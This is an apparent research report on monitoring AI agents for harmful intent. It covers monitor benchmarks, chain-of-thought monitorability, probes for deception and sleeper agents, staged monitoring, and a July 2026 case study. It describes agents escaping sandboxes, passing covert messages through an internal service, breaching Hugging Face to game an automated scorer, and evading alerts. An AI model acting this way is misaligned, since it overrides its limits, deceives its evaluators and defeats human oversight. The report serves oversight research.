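| GPT-4o | 0.613 |
| Three Qwen3Guard safety filters | 0.175 to 0.261 |

The safety filters did worst, and the researchers conclude that training on openly harmful examples does not carry over to this task. The human score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed only moderately, which suggests that many cases were ambiguous.

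Early warning was much harder. When Gemma3-27B had only the first 40% of the steps, its average score dropped from 0.839 to about 0.26, and the probe's fell to 0.04. Most models' scores fell, although GPT-4o did better on the shorter versions. The shorter versions are the more useful test for an overseer because earlier detection leaves more time to respond.

The researchers also calculated how the models would perform if 8% of cases were harmful. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but miss 31% of the harmful plans. Gemma3-27B would miss only 14%, but about two in three of its alarms would be false. None of the seven models compared could catch three-quarters of the harmful plans while keeping at least 70% of its alarms correct. The 8% comes from data on malicious requests by users, but harmful plans by agents are probably much rarer. If one case in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in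 160 of Gemma3-27B's alarms would be real.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering usually lowered their scores on this task, with Qwen3-30B falling from 0.796 to 0.588. In the cases these models missed, they often treated a step as trustworthy because it followed a formal procedure, or judged each step separately and overlooked the pattern. Bratman's theory helps explain why judging steps separately is so damaging, since an intention shows in how steps depend on one another.

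GPT-5-mini wrote all the trajectories in *PreAct-Bench*, and each has only five to ten steps. Real agents may take hundreds, and their plans may be less tidy. *PreAct-Bench* also tests only whether a monitor can tell that harm is coming. *PASTABench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also measures whether the monitor intervenes at the right time.

### Preparation with an innocent use

Much preparation is dual-use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful goals. A security tester and an intruder both look for open ports and weak passwords. If the steps are equally efficient for both goals, observing them does not change the odds given by the inverse-planning formula, no matter how many are observed.

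An innocent explanation is also easy to find. In *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-30B reviewed a plan for managing a dependent relative's money. The plan moved funds through an intermediary account and gave the family only summaries, in part to "reduce scrutiny". The model described the account as common practice and attributed the reduced scrutiny to privacy. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so it is more useful to ask whether the stated purpose requires the step. Privacy might justify withholding individual transactions from the family, but not from an independent auditor.

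An agent can foresee harm that is not part of its plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a worker who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned. The worker does not aim to hurt anyone, and would not look for another way to poison the residents if the pump broke. An agent that deletes records it knows a hospital needs, just to free up disk space, is similar. A monitor looking only for signs of intention would find the aim of freeing disk space, so it should also look for harm that the agent has noticed and accepted.

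### Intent that appears only at the last step

An agent might form a harmful intention only when it acts. The encyclopedia notes that people can wave an arm intentionally without having planned to, and some philosophers distinguish this "intention in action" from an intention for the future. An agent could spend a week on honest security work, come across an unprotected payment system, and decide in one sentence to use it. Its earlier reasoning would contain no harmful intention because the agent had not yet formed one.

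In such a case, even someone who could read the agent's intentions perfectly would have almost no warning. Overseers could still notice that the agent had gained the means to do serious harm through its honest work. In Cano Córdoba's terms, its agency over a harmful outcome would have risen while its intention quotient was still low.

### Plans that no single agent holds

Several agents can also carry out a plan that none of them knows in full. One might list the employees with administrator rights, another build a copy of the company's login page, and a third email a link to everyone on a list. Each could believe it is helping with a staff training exercise. If a coordinating agent divided up the work, its notes may contain the intention missing from the other agents' traces.

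A group of agents may also have no coordinator. Cano Córdoba's method covers only single agents, and he leaves open what philosophers call responsibility voids, in which a group should answer for an outcome that no member intended. A monitor reading each agent's trace in such a group would find no intent to cause the outcome.

Overseers can consider the agents' steps together and ask what goal they would serve. Suppose one workload in 1,000 is an attack, and overseers observe three steps, each three times as likely in an attack as in ordinary work. One step alone raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the steps are independent pieces of evidence, all three raise it to 2.6%, which may justify a closer look.

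Overseers must first know which agents to consider together. A company with 1,000 agents has more than 166 million possible groups of three, and many would look suspicious by chance. Shared files, messages and common instructions can narrow the search, so overseers need records of how agents are connected as well as what each one thought and did.

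## How well monitors read reasoning text and internal activity

Records of an agent's reasoning and actions help overseers only if a monitor can recognise a harmful plan in them. Most monitors are language models that read text. During 2026, developers and government testers found that the newest agents reveal less in their text than earlier ones did, and developers now also examine the agents' internal activity.

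### From transcript to alert

Overseers give a text monitor written instructions on what to look for and all or part of a transcript, which records an agent's task, reasoning, tool calls and results in order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, compares monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the monitor gives each run a score from 0 to 1, the probability that the run deserves a flag, and flags runs that score above a threshold. METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent does only its main task. In the other runs, the agent also has a side task. METR leaves the instructions for the side task out of the transcript, because a monitor that could read them would already know about the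 task.

A flag goes to a person or to a more thorough monitor. A 5% false alarm rate is convenient for comparing agents, but a company that checks millions of sessions a day would need a far stricter threshold, which would make the monitor miss more harmful runs.

Early in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, they trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat by making the tests pass without doing the work. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the actions. Agents at that time often wrote out what they were about to do, but when the researchers penalised the model for this during training, it learned to cheat without writing out its plans.

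### Three kinds of test

A monitor might look for more than cheating on programming tasks, so Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In each, an agent does a task and a monitor answers a question about how the agent did it.

- An intervention test changes something in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.
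- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems. The monitor has to determine which route the agent took.
- An outcome-property test uses a property of the result that the researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats. The monitor has to predict it from the agent's reasoning or actions.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears:

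score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score treats missed harmful cases and false alarms alike, so it is better suited to comparing agents than to deciding whether to rely on a monitor. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.81. A monitor that catches 82% and clears 99% gets the same score, although it raises a tenth as many false alarms.

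Guan and colleagues found that agents became easier to monitor as their chains of thought got longer. Monitors that read only the chain of thought also did much better than those that read only the actions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), adds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power or gives up a little ability, which the researchers call a monitorability tax. They trained each model in this comparison only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

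This is encouraging for oversight of agents that think for a long time before they act. But long transcripts are harder to read, for language models as well as people. *Classifier context rot* (2026), a study published on LessWrong, found that monitors miss more attacks as transcripts grow, though the increase is smaller when they can reason before answering. Checking at several points instead of once at the end improved detection. It can also raise the alarm earlier, which matters at least as much when the damage is irreversible.

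Monitoring also improved when the researchers asked agents follow-up questions, such as whether a hint had influenced the answer, and gave the monitor the reasoning the agents wrote before replying. The improvement was largest when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, because the agents admitted less in them than in their reasoning.

### What a good score leaves open

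*Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, calls these tests a valuable step but points out that only the outcome-property tests are about detecting harmful actions. An agent that mentions the hints it uses might be much less open about a plan its overseers would stop.

Intervention tests can also make an agent look more secretive than it is. In April 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). But Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations labeled unfaithful were faithful by other measures.

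The outcome-property tests have a different weakness because they depend on agents misbehaving. OpenAI notes that better-aligned models misbehave less often in tests, which leaves less to measure. Under Astra's system card, a result from such a test can be reported with as few as three positive cases. Three cases provide little evidence of how well a monitor would catch one plan among millions of sessions.

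OpenAI also lists limited realism and evaluation awareness among the drawbacks. Comparisons between agents still have some value. If one model is caught less often than its predecessor on the same test, something has changed, even if the test cannot predict how many real plans a monitor would miss.

### Control over the chain of thought

Monitoring an agent's reasoning depends on the agent being unable to write whatever reasoning it likes. OpenAI calls the ability to control one's reasoning "controllability" and measures it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. The score is the share of chains of thought in which the model follows the instruction.

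At the start of 2026, reasoning models were very bad at controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, gives 13 models scores between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many models wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction about how to reason, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores only slightly. Longer reasoning lowered the scores, and one small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

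By September this had changed. Long texts are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between texts of similar length. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. These figures come only from question-answering tasks, so they are not exactly comparable with the range reported in March, but the increase is far too large for that difference to explain. Astra's control also rose during reinforcement learning, the stage at which the small open model's control had fallen.

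A model's ability to control its reasoning text does not prove that it can conceal a plan from a monitor. The tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction, whereas a scheming agent would have to decide on its own to disguise its reasoning and then judge what a monitor would find suspicious. Some forms of control, such as writing in lowercase, would also leave a plan readable. It is harder for a model to keep the important reasoning out of the text while still doing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra wrote about something unrelated and answered a question correctly, but the question asked for a name that the model could simply recall.

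OpenAI's view that Astra cannot yet hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text rests on a search that found no such hidden reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), thezvi's commentary on the system card, counts this view among the claims that seem unjustified. In March, overseers could argue that models were unable to shape their reasoning even when asked. Astra's high control over its reasoning is best read as the loss of that reassurance.

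### Less text, and text that reassures

Astra is also harder to monitor when nobody asks it to hide anything. In OpenAI's version of the tests by Guan and colleagues, Astra's chain of thought revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing at all. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in a few environments. In one of these, which involved health questions, Astra gave a rationale that looked independent for an answer the researchers had influenced.

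Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement was real progress, because Astra's answers more often cited what had influenced them. In one environment, however, Astra scored better only because it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol, and OpenAI found no reduction in Astra's intent to hide.

The company also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of its own systems without alerting the monitors. A sensitive monitor with access to the whole transcript missed almost none of the successful sabotage, while a monitor limited to the chain of thought missed much more of it. These results also suggest that monitors miss better-prepared sabotage more often than standard tests indicate. OpenAI's production monitor gives each alert a priority, and only the highest-priority alerts page the security team immediately. Astra sometimes avoided triggering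 those, and the team may see a lower-priority alert too late.

A monitor can do worse when it reads more text. Exame reports that in a UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse. The reasoning may have included an innocent explanation of the action, which the monitor accepted. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research with a similar result, in which monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

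This can be reconciled with the 2025 results if the text helps when it contains the intention and hurts when it contains an excuse. Overseers do not know in advance which it will contain, but they can run both monitors and raise an alarm if either one flags a violation. In the UK AISI example, the pair would miss only the violations that both monitors miss, which is at most 19% of them, or about 10% if the monitors' errors were independent. However, the false alarms of both would add up, and the errors are unlikely to be independent if both monitors run on the same model. OpenAI had for a time asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

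### The December 2026 figures from UK AISI

In May 2026, Taylor's personal view was that oversight was "not great, not terrible", and that people could usually catch an AI that deliberately did something bad. By December, pre-release tests that Taylor and colleagues had run on new models supported a less optimistic view. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the main figures.

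The institute used mathematics problems to test how much models can do without writing down any reasoning. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested before it solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. Both times are estimates, and a plan for sabotage, unlike a mathematics problem, has no definite answer. Even so, Astra can do some calculations internally that earlier models had to write out in readable text.

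Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the institute asked them to, but they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. A plan that needs days of written reasoning may therefore still appear somewhere in the text. The report has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, when they haven't been told to.

In another experiment, models tried to leave a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and the newest model tested, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%.

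The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. With those included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The 16% is more relevant to how often a model would cause trouble if someone told it to escape, while the 45% is a better guide for an agent that has already decided to act. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This fits the argument that demanding plans leave more evidence, but it gives overseers little reassurance about an agent that needs only a few simple steps. If preparation lets an agent replace a complicated sequence with a short one, it removes the part that action monitors are best at catching.

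UK AISI found signs that models respond to being watched. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI has seen agents write much less once they learn of a monitor. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

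### Probes on internal activity

A model that writes less still has to compute, and probes examine that computation instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b.

A probe computes a score from the model's activations a, using weights w and a constant b. Training chooses w and b so that the score is high for one kind of example, such as lies, and low for another, such as honest statements. Calculating the score takes far less computation than producing a token, so a developer can run a probe all the time.

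In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how well probes detect deception from the internal activity of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one probe on pairs of simple statements in which the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive, and another on short role-playing scenes. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model hid its insider trading from its manager and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

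The best probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one in 96% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for a useless probe. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses.

These results are impressive for such a simple method, but the researchers judged them not good enough for a robust defence. A 1% false alarm rate is too high for most services. The training examples also came from a model that had been told to deceive or was playing a role. A probe trained on them might recognise conversations about deception, or the feeling of playing a role if a model has anything like it, and miss an agent that deceives for its own reasons. Developers cannot easily check this because they have few confirmed examples of such agents.

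A probe also needs access to the activations. Model developers have it, and businesses that rent a model usually do not.

### OpenAI's staged monitoring

Probes are most useful as a first filter. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system that first runs activation classifiers on every token a model produces. When a classifier is triggered, automated investigators examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events, using progressively more computing power. By October, reviewer models checked the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full transcript before deciding whether to call in a person, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

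The later stages matter because, as OpenAI notes, approving a long-running model's actions one at a time does not reveal what the whole sequence is for.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. If the alert points to a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. The full process can therefore take an hour, during which a model writing 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 tokens. That response time is fast enough for a plan that unfolds over days but far too slow for one that ends in a nine-second deletion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

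There is some evidence that the system works in practice, though it comes from two cases in which the agents did something visible. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July Hugging Face records through the system, and it raised an early alert.

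A staged system can only pass on what its earlier stages notice. If a probe, a reviewer and an investigator each recognise 90% of the plans that reach them, about 73% of plans reach a person. The random recheck of 5% of the activity that the probes cleared would raise this by less than half a percentage point. The quality of the probes therefore limits what the later stages can catch, except in activity that skips the probes.

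### Turning activity into words

A probe detects only what someone chose in advance to look for, so a probe for deception may not flag an agent that is working out how to obtain a password. Another approach is to translate the activations into text, so that a person or a monitor can read what the model is representing at a given moment without first choosing what to look for.

Anthropic now puts much of its effort into tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the company's researchers have found it hard to explain a model's workings completely, but that these tools work well enough to serve as a basis for monitors in daily use. The team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence, because a translation can be fluent but wrong, and there is usually no independent record of what the model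 was representing to check it against.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how readings of a model's internal activity can be used as evidence in Anthropic's audits. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript, and a judge scores a given internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a particular choice the model made. For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

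cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. An overseer who learns that a model treated a test as a test, and chose accordingly, still does not know whether it would have behaved worse outside the test.

The published percentages would also leave out a plan that an agent holds in reserve. The scale gives a score of 2 to 5 when the evidence is weak, or when a state is present but unconnected to anything the model does, so such a plan would score 5 at most.

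### A plan between the moments of thinking about it

If an agent works out a harmful plan on Monday, does honest work for three days, and returns to the plan on Friday, would a probe find any sign of the plan on Wednesday?

An agent can have a plan without currently thinking about it, just as people can have intentions while asleep. For a language model to keep a plan, the plan has to be stored somewhere. It may be in the agent's notes or earlier transcript, where a text monitor can look for it, or in the cache of intermediate results that the model keeps during a session. Alternatively, the agent may have stored nothing but have a disposition in its weights that would lead it to the same plan again when it meets the same opportunity.

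In the last case, there may be nothing to find on Wednesday. The weights are the same every day, and activations arise only as the model processes text. If the text is about a spreadsheet and the disposition plays no part in handling it, the activations may look just like those of an honest agent.

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) tested models that Anthropic had trained, for its earlier *Sleeper Agents* study, to behave well until a particular signal appeared in the prompt and then to misbehave. A simple probe separated the prompts on which a model would misbehave from the rest almost perfectly. This is encouraging for detecting misbehaviour when a model is about to act, but the probe did not flag the same model when the signal was absent, even though its hidden disposition was the same. Anthropic trained the bad behaviour into these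 models deliberately, which may have made it easier to detect than a disposition that arose by accident.

Within a single session, it is less clear whether a probe could detect a hidden plan. The model draws on its cache to process each new token, so a plan made on Monday could leave a faint trace in its activations while it works on a spreadsheet on Wednesday. The tests by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do not settle the question, because the model in them was deceiving someone at the time. An agent that does its ordinary work honestly while it waits to act has no need to lie until someone asks about its plan.

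Overseers should therefore expect the signal to come in short episodes. Suppose an agent writes 8.64 million tokens a day and thinks about its plan ten times, for 200 tokens (two seconds) each time. A monitor that examines one random minute in every hour has about a 15% chance of catching at least one of these episodes. A classifier that runs on every token examines all ten, which is the strongest argument for OpenAI's more expensive design.

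How the monitor combines the scores also matters. If the probe's score is 0.9 during the episodes and 0.1 otherwise, the average for the day is 0.1002, and no threshold could separate this from an honest day. An average over each stretch of 200 tokens would reach 0.9 ten times. But a day contains 43,200 such stretches, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 stretches would produce about four false alarms a day for each agent.

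Overseers can improve these odds by monitoring most closely when the agent has a reason to return to its plan. An agent that is waiting for an opportunity has to recognise it, so a new login, wider permissions or news that a monitor is down may prompt it to think about the plan. Writing a summary before the context window fills up may do the same, because an agent that wants to continue the plan afterwards has to pass the plan on.

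Monitors can also prompt an agent to think about a hidden plan by asking about it. Follow-up questions in OpenAI's 2025 tests drew out reasoning that the agents had not written down before. A probe could read an agent's internal activity while it considers its reply. An agent asked whether it has unmentioned plans must either represent the answer or fail to connect the question with the plan. Asking might be a better test than waiting for the subject to come up, though an agent that gets the question every day will learn to expect it.

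Timing is less of a constraint when developers investigate after the fact. A standard transformer's weights and the text it processed determine its activations, so a developer that has kept both can recompute the activations later and apply a probe that did not exist when the model ran. If a model reasons at length in hidden states, the developer would also need to store those states or whatever is needed to reproduce them exactly.

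If the agent forms its plan only when the opportunity arrives, a monitor can't find the plan by recomputing internal activity from earlier episodes. The only internal evidence is the activity that produces the tool call, and the monitor has to read it before the harness carries out the call.

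## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. By then, agents at OpenAI had been breaking out of their limits for two months, often in plain view. The case therefore offers rare evidence of how much warning overseers get in practice and how they respond.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, and agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there.

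### From the first message to the breach

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the main events, some of them to the minute.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message | 60 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices at about this time | 46 before |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 15 before |
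| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the run continue | 14 before |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes Artifactory, and a second alert follows | 7 to 6 before |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | 3 before |
| 9 July | Agents escape their sandbox | 2 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises the alarm that leads to the discovery | 8 after |

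The breach began 60 days after the first message and 14 days after the first alert. OpenAI's alarm came 8 days later. By then the attack was over. Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July and announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

The 60 days overstate how long overseers had to detect this attack, because the agent that posted on 12 May only wanted a file that was missing from its task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces the search for Hugging Face logins to about 8:00 on the morning of 9 July, when an agent came across a restricted dataset there and asked others for help. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers about 45 hours later, at 4:38 on 11 July. Once they could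 run commands on one server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of servers. The overseers in the earlier example, who needed up to 32 hours to respond, could have stopped this plan if they had caught the request for logins, but would have been too late if they had waited for the first break-in.

In the earlier weeks, agents had shown that they would look for a way out of the sandbox when a task seemed impossible, and that they could find one. On 13 May, an agent used a login that a Hugging Face user had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that similar activity on 26 May was connected to the July attack, but anyone who had followed up either case would have known what agents might try next.

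### What staff made of the alerts

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others, including the alert of 27 June. Responders correctly traced that alert to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Suspicious network activity may have seemed normal in a test of hacking skill. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the staff already knew roughly what was happening.

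The administrator access that agents had gained a day earlier is an example of the first failure. Responders found it on 5 July, nine days after it began, when they looked into the crash. They then took the service offline, revoked the agents' logins, closed the flaw and rebuilt the system. This also cleared the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents still had the same reasons to look for a way to leave messages, and by the next day they had found a different one.

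Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team saw agents exchange messages and reach the internet in late May, but a different team handled the July crash, and the leaders of the July response did not understand why the message board mattered. Each group had only part of the evidence, and the earlier calculation about combining weak signs applies only if somebody can see all of them.

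The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that agents' more serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model. Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. An earlier response would have gained time and might also have produced a model less inclined to repeat it.

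OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, a verdict that The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls careful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". Hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were, and nobody outside the company knows how many other alerts the staff were handling. But a group of agents breaking out of isolation is a serious finding, however many other alerts there were.

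### Why the agents did it

METR and Redwood Research sent Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to OpenAI to find out what the agents had been trying to do. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

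Most of the agents that used the board were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to use the board. Long reasoning was itself a risk factor for agents of this kind, because it gave them time to run out of permitted approaches.

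The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information that would help them deceive an automated scorer. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had not earned in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. Outsiders first thought that the agents had wanted to steal the answers, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, corrected its account after the investigation.

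This motive would have been hard to infer from actions alone. An agent that wants answers and an agent that wants to know how a scorer works would both search private datasets, so the inverse-planning formula could not have told them apart. The difference could be found in the agents' reasoning text. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wrote that they wanted access to the scorer or information about it. The two motives overlapped, since 89 also mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the reasoning text, and the investigators had no time to check the results closely.

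The agents also openly acknowledged that they had gone too far. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did.

OpenAI describes an agent that wrote that it should not harm systems outside its task, and stopped. Another agent then posted its approval on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and within minutes the first agent went ahead. A monitor that read only the first agent's reasoning up to the pause would have recorded that the agent had considered a harmful option and rejected it. To anticipate the reversal, the monitor would also have had to read the message board.

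On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours of one agent's breakthrough. Most of these agents had not planned to attack Hugging Face before then, so the warning signs came from the shared messages and from the few agents that coordinated the others.

### Reading the records afterwards

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, which the company supplied free. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, so the analysis used roughly $300 of credits per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average transcript was two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years of full-time work.

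The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Because Sol had taken part in the attack, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it was misleading them, although they saw no instance of this.

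The records also covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which agents had produced while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. The false entries the investigators found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find. Fortunately for the investigators, the agents showed little interest in altering their chain of thought, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. They also made little effort to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks.

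The investigation's account of the agents' motives and cooperation is probably right in outline, because it rests on thousands of mutually consistent messages. The investigation provides weaker evidence that no agent was doing something subtler. It also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the history of the missed alerts comes mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI had outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

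### A replay with the new monitors

When the attack took place, OpenAI was already using monitors that read agents' reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but they were not running on these evaluations. The July failure therefore shows the danger of leaving gaps in the monitors' coverage, but provides little evidence about how well they work.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new staged monitoring system. According to Business Today, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Pausing the evaluation within an hour of that alert would almost certainly have prevented the attack.

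However, replaying a known case makes a monitor look better than it is, because the people who build it know what the misbehaviour looked like and can adjust its instructions, thresholds and training examples until the monitor finds it. For its review of past training runs, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the new system benefited from that work, the replay tested it on a case it was partly designed to catch.

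Replaying one attack also cannot measure a monitor's false alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged every hacking evaluation would have passed the test. With tens of thousands of agents in one evaluation, even a 0.1% rate would mean dozens of false alarms.

The recorded agents also behaved as agents do when no one is reading their reasoning. If they had known about the new monitors, they might have written less, as other OpenAI agents have done. The replay ends with the alert, but on 27 June people made the mistake after the alert, when they had to judge what it meant.

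The September incident is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance that a model in training would reach the internet. The alert came within 15 minutes and human review followed three minutes later, while the run was still going. In July, the alarm came ten days after the sandbox escape. However, September is only one case, the model crossed a clear boundary that the system was designed to watch, and OpenAI cannot report incidents that go undetected.

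### Pausing when an alert is unclear

Since the attack, OpenAI has also expected staff to pause an activity if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. This rule may matter more than the faster alerts, because on 27 June OpenAI already had the facts but let the run continue when nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including login details for the security monitoring tool. They reached these secrets at 14:43, more than two hours after the evaluation would have been paused if responders had acted within half an hour of the alert.

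The rule helps only if the system gives an alert the highest priority. An escape to the internet would probably qualify, but the unusual network activity of 27 June was inside OpenAI's research environment, and a monitor might have ranked it lower. Responders must also be awake and willing to stop expensive work. OpenAI is building tools that end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

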